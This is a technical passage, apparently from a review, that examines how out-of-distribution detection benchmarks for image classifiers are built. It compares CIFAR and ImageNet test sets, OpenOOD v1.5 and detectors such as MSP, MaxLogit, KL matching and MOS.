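These accuracies are lower than typical AUROC figures partly because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, whereas OD-test requires one threshold to work on two kinds of unknown image. A detector may rank images well and still fail because the threshold chosen using the digits is wrong for the other images. A user would face the same difficulty, so the stricter test is reasonable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

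A detector with no hyperparameters to tune is one way to avoid this problem. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) proposed such a detector and compared it with MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. Each comparison used one out-of-distribution dataset to choose the settings and the others to compute the scores.

Zhang and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes for tuning and removed those classes from the test. They also held out 1,000 CIFAR test images as known examples. This is stricter than ODIN's procedure but more lenient than OD-test, because tuning still exposes the detector to what Tiny ImageNet pictures look like, even though the test classes are different.

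Training on outlier images can leak more information about the test sets than tuning a couple of settings. Yang and colleagues trained UDG on Tiny ImageNet's training images and included Tiny ImageNet among the six test sets. In the first version of OpenOOD, the classes of the outlier training images also overlapped with the test classes, which Zhang and colleagues say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. For v1.5, they built a separate training set from the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet, after removing 203 related to CIFAR.

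The new outlier set may have reversed the ranking of UDG and outlier exposure (OE), which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outlier images. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, UDG had an average AUROC of 93.8%, against 88.9% for OE. In OpenOOD v1.5, OE scored 94.8% on the near-OOD sets and UDG 89.9%, and OE also led on the far-OOD sets. The two benchmarks used somewhat different test sets, but they also used different training outliers. Yang and colleagues trained on a mixture that included known classes, and UDG is designed to separate those classes from the outliers, a step that clean outliers don't need.

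### A different test in every paper

Even researchers who avoid these mistakes can reach different conclusions by choosing different datasets. Zhang and colleagues listed the known and unknown sets used in more than 100 papers from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They found no consistent pattern, and several of the papers used sets with known defects. The inconsistency continued after the first release of OpenOOD, which was meant to end it. Papers on "open-set recognition", a field with essentially the same goal, use more consistent tests, but these usually split one small dataset, for example into six known CIFAR-10 classes and four unknown ones.

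*No True State-of-the-Art?* examines how much the choice of datasets matters. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis under the same conditions, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as known data and seven datasets as unknown data. Excluding pairs with overlapping classes left 16 pairs. They repeated the experiments with a tenth of the training images, and again with ODIN and Mahalanobis tuned on out-of-distribution samples.

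The table gives the number of pairs, out of 16, on which the first detector had the higher AUROC.

| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data | All data, tuned on OOD | 10% of data, tuned on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

With all the training data, the detectors' ranking is fairly stable. Fourteen wins out of 16 would be unlikely if two detectors were equally good, even though the pairs share only three sets of known classes. But a typical paper tests far fewer than 16 pairs. A researcher who happened to test only the four pairs on which ODIN beats Mahalanobis could report that ODIN wins every time, even though it loses on the other twelve.

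The amount of training data had a larger effect than tuning. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full data but on only three with the reduced data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, the table of how features vary together, which is hard to estimate from few images. Their own distance-based method doesn't use this matrix, and it beat Mahalanobis on ten pairs with the reduced data but on only four with the full data, which fits their explanation.

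They also built two small examples with points on a plane to show that no detector of either type can be best in every case. In each example, a straight line separates two known classes, and the classifier is more confident about points farther from the line. In the first, the unknown points lie far from the line and from all the known points. The classifier is more confident about them than about the known points, so the MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second, the unknown points lie close to the line, next to a few stray known points. The MSP gets 100%, but the distance-based detector gets 32.5% because the unknown points are so near the strays. Both classifiers label every known test point correctly, so accuracy doesn't show which detector to use.

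Other studies do not always reproduce even the stable part of the ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the MSP on average beats both ODIN and Mahalanobis on the near-OOD sets (88.0% AUROC against 82.9% and 84.2%) and on the far-OOD sets. The two studies differ in network, training and test sets, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

Which detector looks better can also depend on the measure a paper reports. Across the six test sets that Yang and colleagues used with CIFAR-10, ODIN did better than the MSP on FPR95 (52.0% to 58.3%, where lower is better) but worse on AUROC (82.0% to 89.3%).

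Tajwar and colleagues conclude that "detect anything unfamiliar" is too broad a problem to have a best method, and that researchers should study narrower settings in which methods rank consistently. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar finding with nearly 40 methods, but concluded instead that the field needs standard datasets and procedures. A standard test makes results comparable, but it doesn't ensure that they hold for a user whose unknown images differ from those in the test.

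### Ten classes in 32×32 pixels

CIFAR-10 would be a narrow test even with perfect labels and an agreed protocol. Most of its ten classes look very different from one another, and its 32×32-pixel images show little detail. A classifier can learn to tell the classes apart well without learning the fine distinctions it would need to tell a new bird species from a familiar one.

Shafaei and colleagues offer some evidence that results from datasets like CIFAR don't carry over to other datasets. One of their simplest detectors compares an image's raw pixel values with those of its nearest training images. On the smallest images, this detector did as well as the neural methods or better, but on larger images its performance fell towards chance. Image size doesn't fully explain the drop, since the detector did better on STL-10's 96×96 images than on Tiny ImageNet's 64×64 ones. Shafaei and colleagues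 suggest that this was because Tiny ImageNet is more varied.

CIFAR-100 allows a cleaner comparison because it has the same image size and number of images as CIFAR-10. When Shafaei and colleagues switched the known data from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the accuracy of nearly every detector dropped sharply. In a similar comparison by Yang and colleagues, the MSP's average FPR95 rose from 58% to 81%. Researchers can make CIFAR tests harder by using CIFAR-100, but it has only 100 classes. ImageNet lets them study the effect of class number over a much wider range.

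### Why researchers keep using CIFAR

The best argument for CIFAR is that its experiments are practical to repeat. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times on CIFAR but did not repeat training on the full ImageNet benchmark. Repetition matters because results can vary a lot between runs. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, the standard deviation over three runs was 1.9 points for ODIN and 2.4 for Mahalanobis, while their averages differed by 1.3 points, so a single run could have put either method ahead. On the far-OOD sets, OpenGAN's standard deviation was 15.5 points.

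Some methods can be compared only on smaller datasets. Zhang and colleagues did not have the computing resources to run CSI, VOS or NPOS on the full ImageNet benchmark, although VOS and NPOS, which generate artificial outliers during training, did run on a 200-class subset. They also left out methods that train on real outliers from the full benchmark, because it is hard to find outlier images that don't overlap with the test sets. CIFAR is therefore a sensible place to try a new training method, but success there doesn't prove that the method works at scale.

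Small tests can also be hard. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10 as the known data, UDG's FPR95 was 13% on SVHN and 47% on CIFAR-100. Testing on the harder CIFAR-100 can also change which detector looks better. OE's AUROC was almost four points higher than MSP's on SVHN, but about one point lower on CIFAR-100.

*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that safety may depend on cases where known and unknown images have far more in common than those in the CIFAR pair. For example, the images may show the same face with different expressions, one of which the classifier has never learned.

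New work still reports CIFAR results, often on the old test sets. *Catalyst*, by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), is a recent example. It addresses the information lost when a network reduces each of its final feature maps, which are small grids of numbers, to an average. A 2×2 map with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one with 4, 0, 0 and 0, though only the second contains a strong local response. Catalyst recovers some of this information by taking, for example, the maximum of each map, capping it at a fixed limit and adding up the results. It then multiplies an existing detector's score by this sum.

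For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hassan and colleagues averaged results over Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN, all far from CIFAR in content. The name LSUN-Resize usually refers to the noisy resized set that Zhang and colleagues exclude, and simple pixel statistics are enough to detect resized iSUN.

Catalyst's headline result for CIFAR-10 is a 32.87% relative reduction in average FPR95. The best earlier combination of methods had an FPR95 of 19.65%, and Catalyst, combined with a detector called ReAct that caps unusually large features, lowered it to 13.19%. That drop of 6.5 percentage points is still a sizeable gain on these six sets. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, however, Hassan and colleagues report only "marginal gains over SCALE", a detector that Catalyst had clearly beaten in the main test. They suspect that the network's final features are too similar for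 the two datasets, so Catalyst's extra statistics would do little to distinguish them.

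## How are the ImageNet benchmarks built?

ImageNet benchmarks use ImageNet-1K as their known data. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50 validation images per class. Finding unknown images is harder than it was for CIFAR-10, because the 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. A picture of hay, an orange or a plate is unknown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but all three are ImageNet classes. Several ImageNet classes also look very much like others, whereas CIFAR-10's classes are relatively distinct, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.

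For their own tests of ImageNet classifiers, they mostly reused existing test data: two kinds of random noise, Textures, LSUN and Places365. Other researchers built new test sets, which differ mainly in where the unknown images come from and how carefully the images were checked to confirm that they were unknown.

### Four sets from other photo collections

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) took images from four existing collections. For three, they hand-picked classes that do not occur in ImageNet-1K, then randomly sampled images from those classes. They used all of the fourth collection, Textures.

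| Test set | Source collection | Classes selected | Images | Size of the source images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 859,000 photos of over 5,000 species | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | longer side at most 800 pixels |
| SUN | 130,519 photos of 397 kinds of scene | 50 nature scenes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | larger than 200×200 |
| Places | Places365 | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 | shorter side 512 pixels |
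| Textures | 5,640 photos of 47 textures | all 47 | 5,640 | 300×300 to 640×640 |

The count for Places is nominal: Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, give 9,822 images.

Huang and Li resized every test image to 480×480 pixels, 225 times as many pixels as a CIFAR image. This shrinks the shorter side of a Places photograph by only about 6%, whereas a CIFAR test would shrink it to a sixteenth of its length. The aliasing that spoiled the resized LSUN set is therefore much less of a worry. Resizing may still leave artifacts, though, because the smallest SUN pictures have to be enlarged, which blurs them.

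The four sets differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. Textures has few whole objects. The plant set has the finest categories, and its source is messier than most research datasets. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) describes photographs of varying quality, taken with many kinds of camera, with species labels that several citizen scientists verified.

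Ahmed and Courville's objection to pairing two datasets still applies, despite the higher resolution and larger number of classes. All four out-of-distribution sets come from collections other than ImageNet, so a detector can still succeed by recognizing which collection an image came from rather than what it shows. Huang and Li also selected images by class name, so an unknown class can still contain pictures of known objects.

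### Choosing images one at a time

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) objected to selecting images by class name. Textures, for example, has a category "bubbly", while ImageNet has a class "bubble". For their own experiments, they dropped this category and three others that match ImageNet classes, which left 5,160 images in Textures.

They also built a new set, OpenImage-O, from the 125,436 test images of OpenImage-V3, a collection of Flickr photographs gathered without a list of class names or tags. Human labellers judged each image, and 17,632 went into the set as out-of-distribution. Because nobody chose the subjects beforehand, they appear in roughly the same proportions as on Flickr.

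Wang and colleagues argued that this variety makes a detector less likely to do well on OpenImage-O just because it suits one kind of image, as could happen on Textures. As evidence, they ran nine detectors on one network and compared the best AUROC on each set with the average of all nine. The gap was 10.5 points on Textures and 5.6 on OpenImage-O. But it was only 6.1 points on iNaturalist, which contains only plants, so a narrow subject doesn't always give one detector a large lead.

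### Unknown classes from ImageNet itself

ImageNet-1K is a small part of a collection of around 21,000 classes, usually called ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from the general to the specific. The classes outside ImageNet-1K are a natural source of unknown images because researchers collected these images in the same way as the known ones. CIFAR-100 serves much the same purpose for CIFAR-10.

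Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. To their knowledge, it was the first out-of-distribution set made for ImageNet classifiers. They wanted unknown images that differ from the known ones in class but little else. After removing the ImageNet-1K images from the larger ImageNet collection, they ran the rest through ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, and kept those that it confidently assigned to a known class. Graduate students then picked out the visually clear images, which left 2,000. The test treats only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as known, chosen to span most of the broad categories.

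"Natural Adversarial Examples" reported that the ImageNet-O images, which were selected with ResNet-50, also fool other networks. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, detected them at close to chance level.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* and found a bias in this procedure. ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O, and many of the others did quite well.

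ImageNet-O can be hard for most networks and still be unfair to ResNet-50. Suppose two classifiers each mistake 500 of the same 10,000 unknown images for known ones, and they share 250 of these mistakes. On a test set made of the first classifier's 500 mistakes, the first gets every image wrong and the second gets half wrong. The second looks far better than the first, though they are equally good. It also looks far worse than it is, since it got only 5% of the original images wrong.

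Hendrycks and colleagues selected ImageNet-O images that ResNet-50 was confident about, as measured by its maximum softmax probability (MSP). The MSP is therefore bound to do badly on that network, and similar scores may too. Wang and colleagues found on another network that detectors based on features, such as Mahalanobis, did well on ImageNet-O, while those based on logits or softmax probabilities did worse. They attributed this to the information a network discards between its features and its logits. The way the images were selected could also explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because feature-based detectors also did better on Textures, which nobody had filtered with a classifier.

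Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, graded unknown classes by meaning instead of by one network's mistakes. The ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) starts from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes. They used distances in the WordNet tree to choose two groups of 1,000 classes outside ImageNet-1K. The "hard" group is closer in meaning to the known classes than the "easy" group. The benchmark also has smaller tests with birds, cars and aircraft, where experts have already defined what counts as a separate class.

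WordNet distance is only a rough guide to how alike two things look, but it doesn't depend on a classifier, so splits based on it can't favour or penalise a particular network. Vaze and colleagues used such splits to compare networks of many designs, and found that those that classified known images more accurately also tended to detect unknown ones better. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard split and 0.63 on the easy one. This difference would make sense if telling similar classes apart takes the same skill whether both are known or only one is. But within the ResNet family the correlation was almost perfect on both splits, so the difference may come from network design.

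### Classifiers that have already seen the unknown classes

ImageNet-O and the SSB splits are weaker tests for the many newer classifiers that train on the larger ImageNet collection before learning the 1,000 known classes, because these classifiers have already seen labelled examples of the "unknown" classes. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for such models. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer, a newer type of network, did not fit their trend, and noted that it had trained on some of the unknown classes.

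To avoid this overlap, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) added a dataset called Species to the later version of their *Scaling* paper. It has over 700,000 images from the iNaturalist website, sorted into ten groups such as fish, fungi and protozoa. Bitterwolf and colleagues put the number of species at 1,316. Hendrycks and colleagues chose species absent from ImageNet-21K, so that they should be new even to a classifier trained on all of that dataset. They note that iNaturalist has no images for more than half of known species, so some species would still be new to a model trained on the whole site.

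They tested Species on classifiers trained on the cleaned ImageNet-21K. For the one convolutional network among them, the MSP had an AUROC of 76.3% on microorganisms but only 40.1% on amphibians, with an average of 54.6% over the ten groups. The classifier was usually more confident about an unknown amphibian than about a known image. Difficulty can therefore vary widely within a single source, which an average doesn't show. Other researchers later used Species with ImageNet-1K classifiers as well, because a class missing from ImageNet-21K should also be missing from ImageNet-1K, which is a subset of it.

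### Grading difficulty separately for each classifier

Galil and colleagues also drew their unknown images from ImageNet-21K, but they filtered its classes more strictly. They removed:

- the ImageNet-1K classes themselves, and duplicates of them, such as a second class named "hen";
- broader and narrower versions of known classes, such as "bear", because "brown bear" is known;
- objects that usually appear together with a known one, such as "pool table", because "pool ball" is known;
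- classes with fewer than 200 images.

Whether to include look-alikes of ImageNet classes depends on the purpose of the test. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, an ImageNet class, but has a black line across its hindwing. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. Galil and colleagues kept such species by default because an expert can tell them from the ImageNet classes they resemble. Users of their code can remove these species and can also choose whether to include manufactured look-alikes, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls.

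The remaining classes don't form one fixed test. Instead, each classifier gets its own, graded from easy to hard as follows:

1. Take 200 images from each unknown class, and set 50 of them aside for testing.
2. Run the classifier on the other 150 and average its confidence. This average is the severity of the class.
3. Sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one class at a time, so that each position gives a group.
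4. Pick eleven groups at equal steps from the easiest to the hardest, and call them levels 0 to 10.

For class $y$, with estimation images $x_1, \dots, x_{150}$ and a confidence score $\kappa$ such as the MSP, the severity is

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\kappa(x_i)$$

A high severity means that the classifier is confident about images it should reject. Suppose there are only five unknown classes, with severities of 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.48 and 0.70, and each group contains three consecutive classes. The three possible groups have average severities of about 0.23, 0.34 and 0.50, and serve as levels 0, 5 and 10. In the real benchmark, each level has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, which matches the size of ImageNet's validation set.

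Like ImageNet-O, this method uses a classifier's mistakes to choose its test data, but it adds two safeguards. It chooses classes separately for each classifier, so none is tested on classes chosen from another's mistakes. It also uses separate images to measure a class's severity and to run the test, so an image can't enter the test just because the network happened to get it wrong.

Detection got worse with each level for every classifier and was close to chance at level 10. Most unknown classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so a class that is among the easiest for one classifier can be among the hardest for another. There are exceptions, such as the viceroy, which is hard for nearly all of them.

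Results at each level can also show effects that a single average would hide. For one vision transformer, replacing the MSP with ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. For some other networks, however, ODIN became less useful as the difficulty rose.

A drawback is that level 5 contains different classes for different networks, so networks are scored on different tasks at that level. Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons are still valid, and comparing each network at its own median difficulty is reasonable. But someone who wants to know which of two classifiers better rejects a particular set of species needs to test both on the same images. The benchmark also doesn't solve the pretraining problem. Galil and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection, especially at levels 0 to 3, but this pretraining exposes the network to the unknown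 classes, which may account for part of the gain.

### OpenOOD v1.5

Most papers need a fixed test that others can repeat. OpenOOD v1.5 provides one by combining several of these sets. The table shows the full design as Zhang and colleagues describe it, including the CIFAR tests for comparison. The only set not described so far is NINCO, which contains 5,879 individually checked images.

| Known data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Unknown images for tuning | Unknown images for training |
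|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | part of OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes |
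| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | part of OpenImage-O | none |

The ImageNet-1K test uses 45,000 of the 50,000 validation images as the known images and the other 5,000 for tuning. SSB-hard is slightly smaller than the original hard split, with 49,000 images in 980 classes. Zhang and colleagues leave the original training set unchanged, so anyone can test a new post-hoc detector on a downloaded ImageNet classifier without retraining it.

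A tenth of OpenImage-O, 1,763 images, was removed from the test set and used for tuning. As in the CIFAR tests, tuning and test images are not supposed to share classes, but this is harder to verify for OpenImage-O because it has no predefined list of classes.

ImageNet-200 is a smaller test that takes less computation, for researchers who can't run the full one. It has 200 of the 1,000 classes and roughly a fifth of the training images, but it keeps the full-size photographs and the same unknown sets. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, three times for each method, as they did on CIFAR, whereas on the full benchmark they mostly started from published ResNet-50 classifiers. ImageNet-200 also leaves 800 ImageNet classes free to serve as training outliers, so it can include methods such as outlier exposure (OE).

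Sharing the unknown sets makes it easy to compare a detector's results with 200 and 1,000 classes. The network also changes, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" version of both ImageNet tests, which adds images of known classes that look unfamiliar. They include 10,000 ordinary photographs with blur, noise or other damage, sampled from 15 kinds at five strengths. Others show the classes in different styles or come from a second attempt at collecting an ImageNet test set. The detector should accept all of these images, so the test now penalizes it for reacting to appearance alone, which was Ahmed and Courville's concern. Zhang and colleagues found this version considerably harder for all current methods.

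### What "near" and "far" mean on ImageNet

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues classified OOD datasets as near or far by their content. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles one of them. They instead looked at how well existing detectors did on each dataset, and called the harder ones near-OOD and the easier ones far-OOD.

They then observe that AUROC is often much lower on the near sets than on the far ones, and take this to confirm that the groups differ in difficulty. On ImageNet-1K, for example, the MSP scores 76.0% on the near sets and 85.2% on the far sets. But the sorting was meant to produce such a gap, so the gap can't also be evidence that unknown images are harder to detect when they resemble the known classes.

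In the CIFAR groups, the near sets are not always harder to detect than the far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the MSP did slightly better on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%), even though the far sets contain images of digits, textures and scenes.

How difficult a test set is also depends on the detector. In Huang and Li's experiments, the MSP scored highest on iNaturalist out of four sets, with an AUROC of 87.6%, and lowest on Textures, at 74.5%. The Mahalanobis detector, on the same pretrained network, scored highest on Textures (72.1%) and lowest on iNaturalist (46.3%). In OpenOOD v1.5, the near sets can even be easier than the far ones. On ImageNet-200, a post-hoc detector called RankFeat scored 56.9% on the near sets and 38.2% on the far ones.

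The division into near and far groups is only partly circular. SSB-hard would probably count as near under any definition, because its classes are close to the known classes in WordNet and its images come from the same collection. NINCO is harder to place, because more than half of its classes consist of photographs from iNaturalist, the website that also supplied the plants in the far group.

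## Does detection get harder as the number of classes grows?

ImageNet-1K has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. To find out how the number of classes affects the MSP, Huang and Li trained classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet with between 50 and 1,000 classes, and tested each on their four sets of plants, scenes and textures. The MSP's average FPR95, the share of unknown images it accepts, rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

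### What else changed in the experiment

All the classifiers used the same 101-layer architecture, ResNetv2-101. Huang and Li used 700 training images per class, so the 50-class classifier was trained on 35,000 images and the 1,000-class classifier on 700,000. Extra training data usually helps, so the larger training sets probably offset part of the decline in detection performance.

They also ran a version with the total fixed at 35,000 training images, which leaves only 35 per class when there are 1,000 classes. Detection declined more steeply in this version. On iNaturalist, the MSP's FPR95 rose by 56.7 points as the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000, compared with 42.3 points in the first version. The amount of data therefore matters, but detection got much worse whether the total grew or stayed fixed.

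Classification accuracy is harder to rule out as a cause. Fifty classes drawn at random will rarely include several similar breeds of dog, so the 50-class classifier probably made few mistakes. A classifier trained on all 1,000 classes gets about a quarter of the known images wrong. Images that are hard to classify tend to have a low MSP, so the threshold must drop to accept them.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, varied accuracy while keeping the classes fixed. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. Average detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, then fell slightly among more accurate networks. The rise was steep for the MSP, so accuracy can affect it even when the number of classes stays the same. But most of the less accurate networks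 had trained on images altered to fool them, which also changes their logits, so we can't tell from these results how much of Huang and Li's 60-point rise came from accuracy.

Pretraining complicates the experiment further. Huang and Li say they used pretrained networks as feature extractors in all their experiments, and in the main ones they retrained only the last layer. If they did the same here, even the 50-class classifier used features learned from all 1,000 classes. This would help isolate the effect of adding outputs, but a network trained on only 50 classes might behave differently.

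Geometry offers one reason to expect a decline. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) analyses a simple model in which each known class is a round cloud of points, and the unknown images form another cloud in the middle. Each known centre lies at distance $\alpha$ from the unknown centre and $\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ from every other known centre. The detector adds up a point's closeness to all $k$ known classes. Leaving out a constant factor, the average scores are

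$$\text{known: } 1 + (k-1)\,e^{-\alpha^2/2} \qquad\qquad \text{unknown: } k\,e^{-\alpha^2/4}$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and ten classes, the average score is 1.00 for known images and 0.18 for unknown ones. With 50 classes, the averages are 1.02 and 0.92, and with 60 classes the unknown images score higher, at 1.10 compared with 1.02. Each added class raises the unknown score more than the known score because its centre is closer to the middle, where the unknown images lie, than to the other known classes. Real unknown images may lie elsewhere, so the model shows only that detection can get worse for this reason.

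### Similar classes and the MSP

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on how similar the classes are. If a photograph could show any of five similar dog breeds, the classifier may divide its probability among all five. The MSP is then low even though the classifier recognizes the picture as a dog.

The invented images below show how this can mislead a detector. The classifier has 1,000 classes.

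| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, with five similar classes | five of 10, 995 of 0 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Known, with no similar class | one of 10, 999 of 0 | 0.96 | 10 |
| Unknown | one of 6, 999 of 0 | 0.29 | 6 |

The MSP ranks the unknown image above the first known image, so a detector that accepts that known image must also accept the unknown one. The maximum logit ranks both known images above the unknown one.

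The mistake here comes from adding similar classes, not from the number of classes itself. With only ten classes, a known image with one logit of 10 and nine of 0 would have an MSP of nearly 1.00, and the unknown image, with one logit of 6 and nine of 0, would have an MSP of 0.98. Adding 990 unrelated classes, all with logits of 0, lowers these values to 0.96 and 0.29, which makes the two images easier to separate.

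Random subsets of ImageNet add both kinds. If a dog breed has four look-alikes among the 1,000 classes, a random 50-class subset containing that breed will include only 0.2 of them on average. Huang and Li's result fits this explanation, but they didn't vary similarity separately from class count.

The logarithm of the MSP shows what the softmax does to the score:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_i f_i(x) - \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(x))$$

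The last term, the energy score, is 11.6 for the known image with five similar classes and 7.2 for the unknown image, so subtracting it more than cancels the known image's four-point lead in maximum logit.

### Using the maximum logit

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed MaxLogit, a post-hoc detector that uses the largest logit as its score, without the softmax. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 90.22%, almost the same as the MSP's 90.08%. The gain was larger for ResNet-50 classifiers with many classes. The average rose from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, which here serves as the known data.

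A researcher who tested MaxLogit only on CIFAR-10 would have had little reason to use it. *NegRefine* (2025) describes a similar problem with a newer detector that compares images with class names. The detector did slightly worse than two earlier methods on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the small number of classes, which makes known and unknown images easy to separate already and leaves little for the new method to improve.

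The gain on Places365 also varies greatly with the unknown images. These are the AUROC figures, in per cent, from Hendrycks and colleagues:

| Unknown images | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93 | 96 |
| Noise with two pixel values | 89 | 93 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 72 | 98 |
| Textures | 65 | 79 |
| Places69, other kinds of scene | 61 | 64 |
| Average | 76.0 | 85.8 |

The blobs account for about half of the average gain. On Places69, the only set that closely resembles the known data, the gain was three points, but FPR95 worsened from 88% to 89%.

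OpenOOD v1.5 shows much the same pattern on ImageNet-1K, where MaxLogit beat the MSP by 4.3 points of AUROC on the far sets but by only 0.4 on the near ones. An unfamiliar scene or animal that looks enough like a known class can probably produce a high logit, and skipping the softmax doesn't help with that.

The Places365 results also count against a simple rule that more classes make detection harder. The ImageNet and Places365 classifiers were both tested on two kinds of noise, the blobs, and Textures. The MSP tied on one kind of noise and did better with the ImageNet classifier on the other three sets, even though ImageNet has nearly three times as many classes. On Textures, it scored 80% with ImageNet and 65% with Places365. Scene classes may overlap more than object classes, which would spread the classifier's probability over more of them.

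Hendrycks and colleagues designed a second detector, KL matching, to check their explanation. For each class, it averages the softmax outputs of the images the classifier assigns to that class, which gives a typical pattern. It then measures how far a new image's output is from the nearest pattern. If the classifier usually splits its probability among five breeds for images of a certain terrier, a new image with the same split looks normal despite its low MSP. KL matching scored 88.7% on ImageNet and 85.8% on Places365, about as well as MaxLogit.

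In Huang and Li's tests with all 1,000 classes, KL matching had an average FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 77.0% for the MSP. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage on ImageNet-1K: 0.6 AUROC points on the near sets and 2.4 on the far ones. On CIFAR-10, KL matching trailed the MSP by eight to nine points, perhaps because CIFAR-10 has few similar classes for the patterns to describe.

Skipping the softmax doesn't always help, even with larger networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score on three networks. The MSP had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d, the energy score had the lowest on MobileNetV3, and MaxLogit had the lowest on Swin Transformer.

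### Sorting the classes into groups

Huang and Li addressed the problem by changing the classifier's output. Their method, MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gives each group its own softmax. Each group also has a category called "others" for images that belong to other groups.

During training, a photograph of a beagle has the label "beagle" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. Every training image is therefore also an outlier for seven groups, so MOS needs no separate set of outliers. The training loss is the sum of the usual classification losses for the eight groups.

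For group $k$, with classes $\mathcal{G}_k$ including "others", the probability of "others" is

$$p^k_{\text{others}}(x) = \frac{\exp(f^k_{\text{others}}(x))}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{G}_k}\exp(f^k_c(x))}$$

and the score is

$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x) = -\min_{1\le k\le K} p^k_{\text{others}}(x)$$

where $K$ is the number of groups. Suppose a known dog gets an "others" probability of 0.02 in the animal group and at least 0.95 in every other group. Its score is −0.02. An unknown image with "others" probabilities between 0.60 and 0.99 scores −0.60, so MOS ranks it below the dog. If the classifier hesitates between five breeds, it divides the probability within the animal group but can still give "others" almost none. The score for "minimum others", which gives MOS its name, is thus largely unaffected by confusion between similar classes in the same group.

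MOS reduced average FPR95 on Huang and Li's four sets from the MSP's 77.0% to 40.0%, with almost no loss of classification accuracy, which fell from 75.20% to 75.16%. It did best on iNaturalist, with an FPR95 of 9.3%, but on Textures its 60.4% was worse than KL matching's 49.7%.

MOS also degraded less than the MSP as classes were added. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 rose by 4.8 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, while the MSP's rose by 42.3. MOS still got much worse in the version with a fixed amount of training data, where its FPR95 on Places rose by 38.7 points, compared with 73.5 points for the MSP (from 14.5% to 88.0%).

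Huang and Li also varied the groups. The table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, for WordNet-based and random groups.

| Number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.0 | 68.3 |
| 36 | 42.3 | 67.0 |
| 225 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
| 789 | 81.4 | 80.9 |

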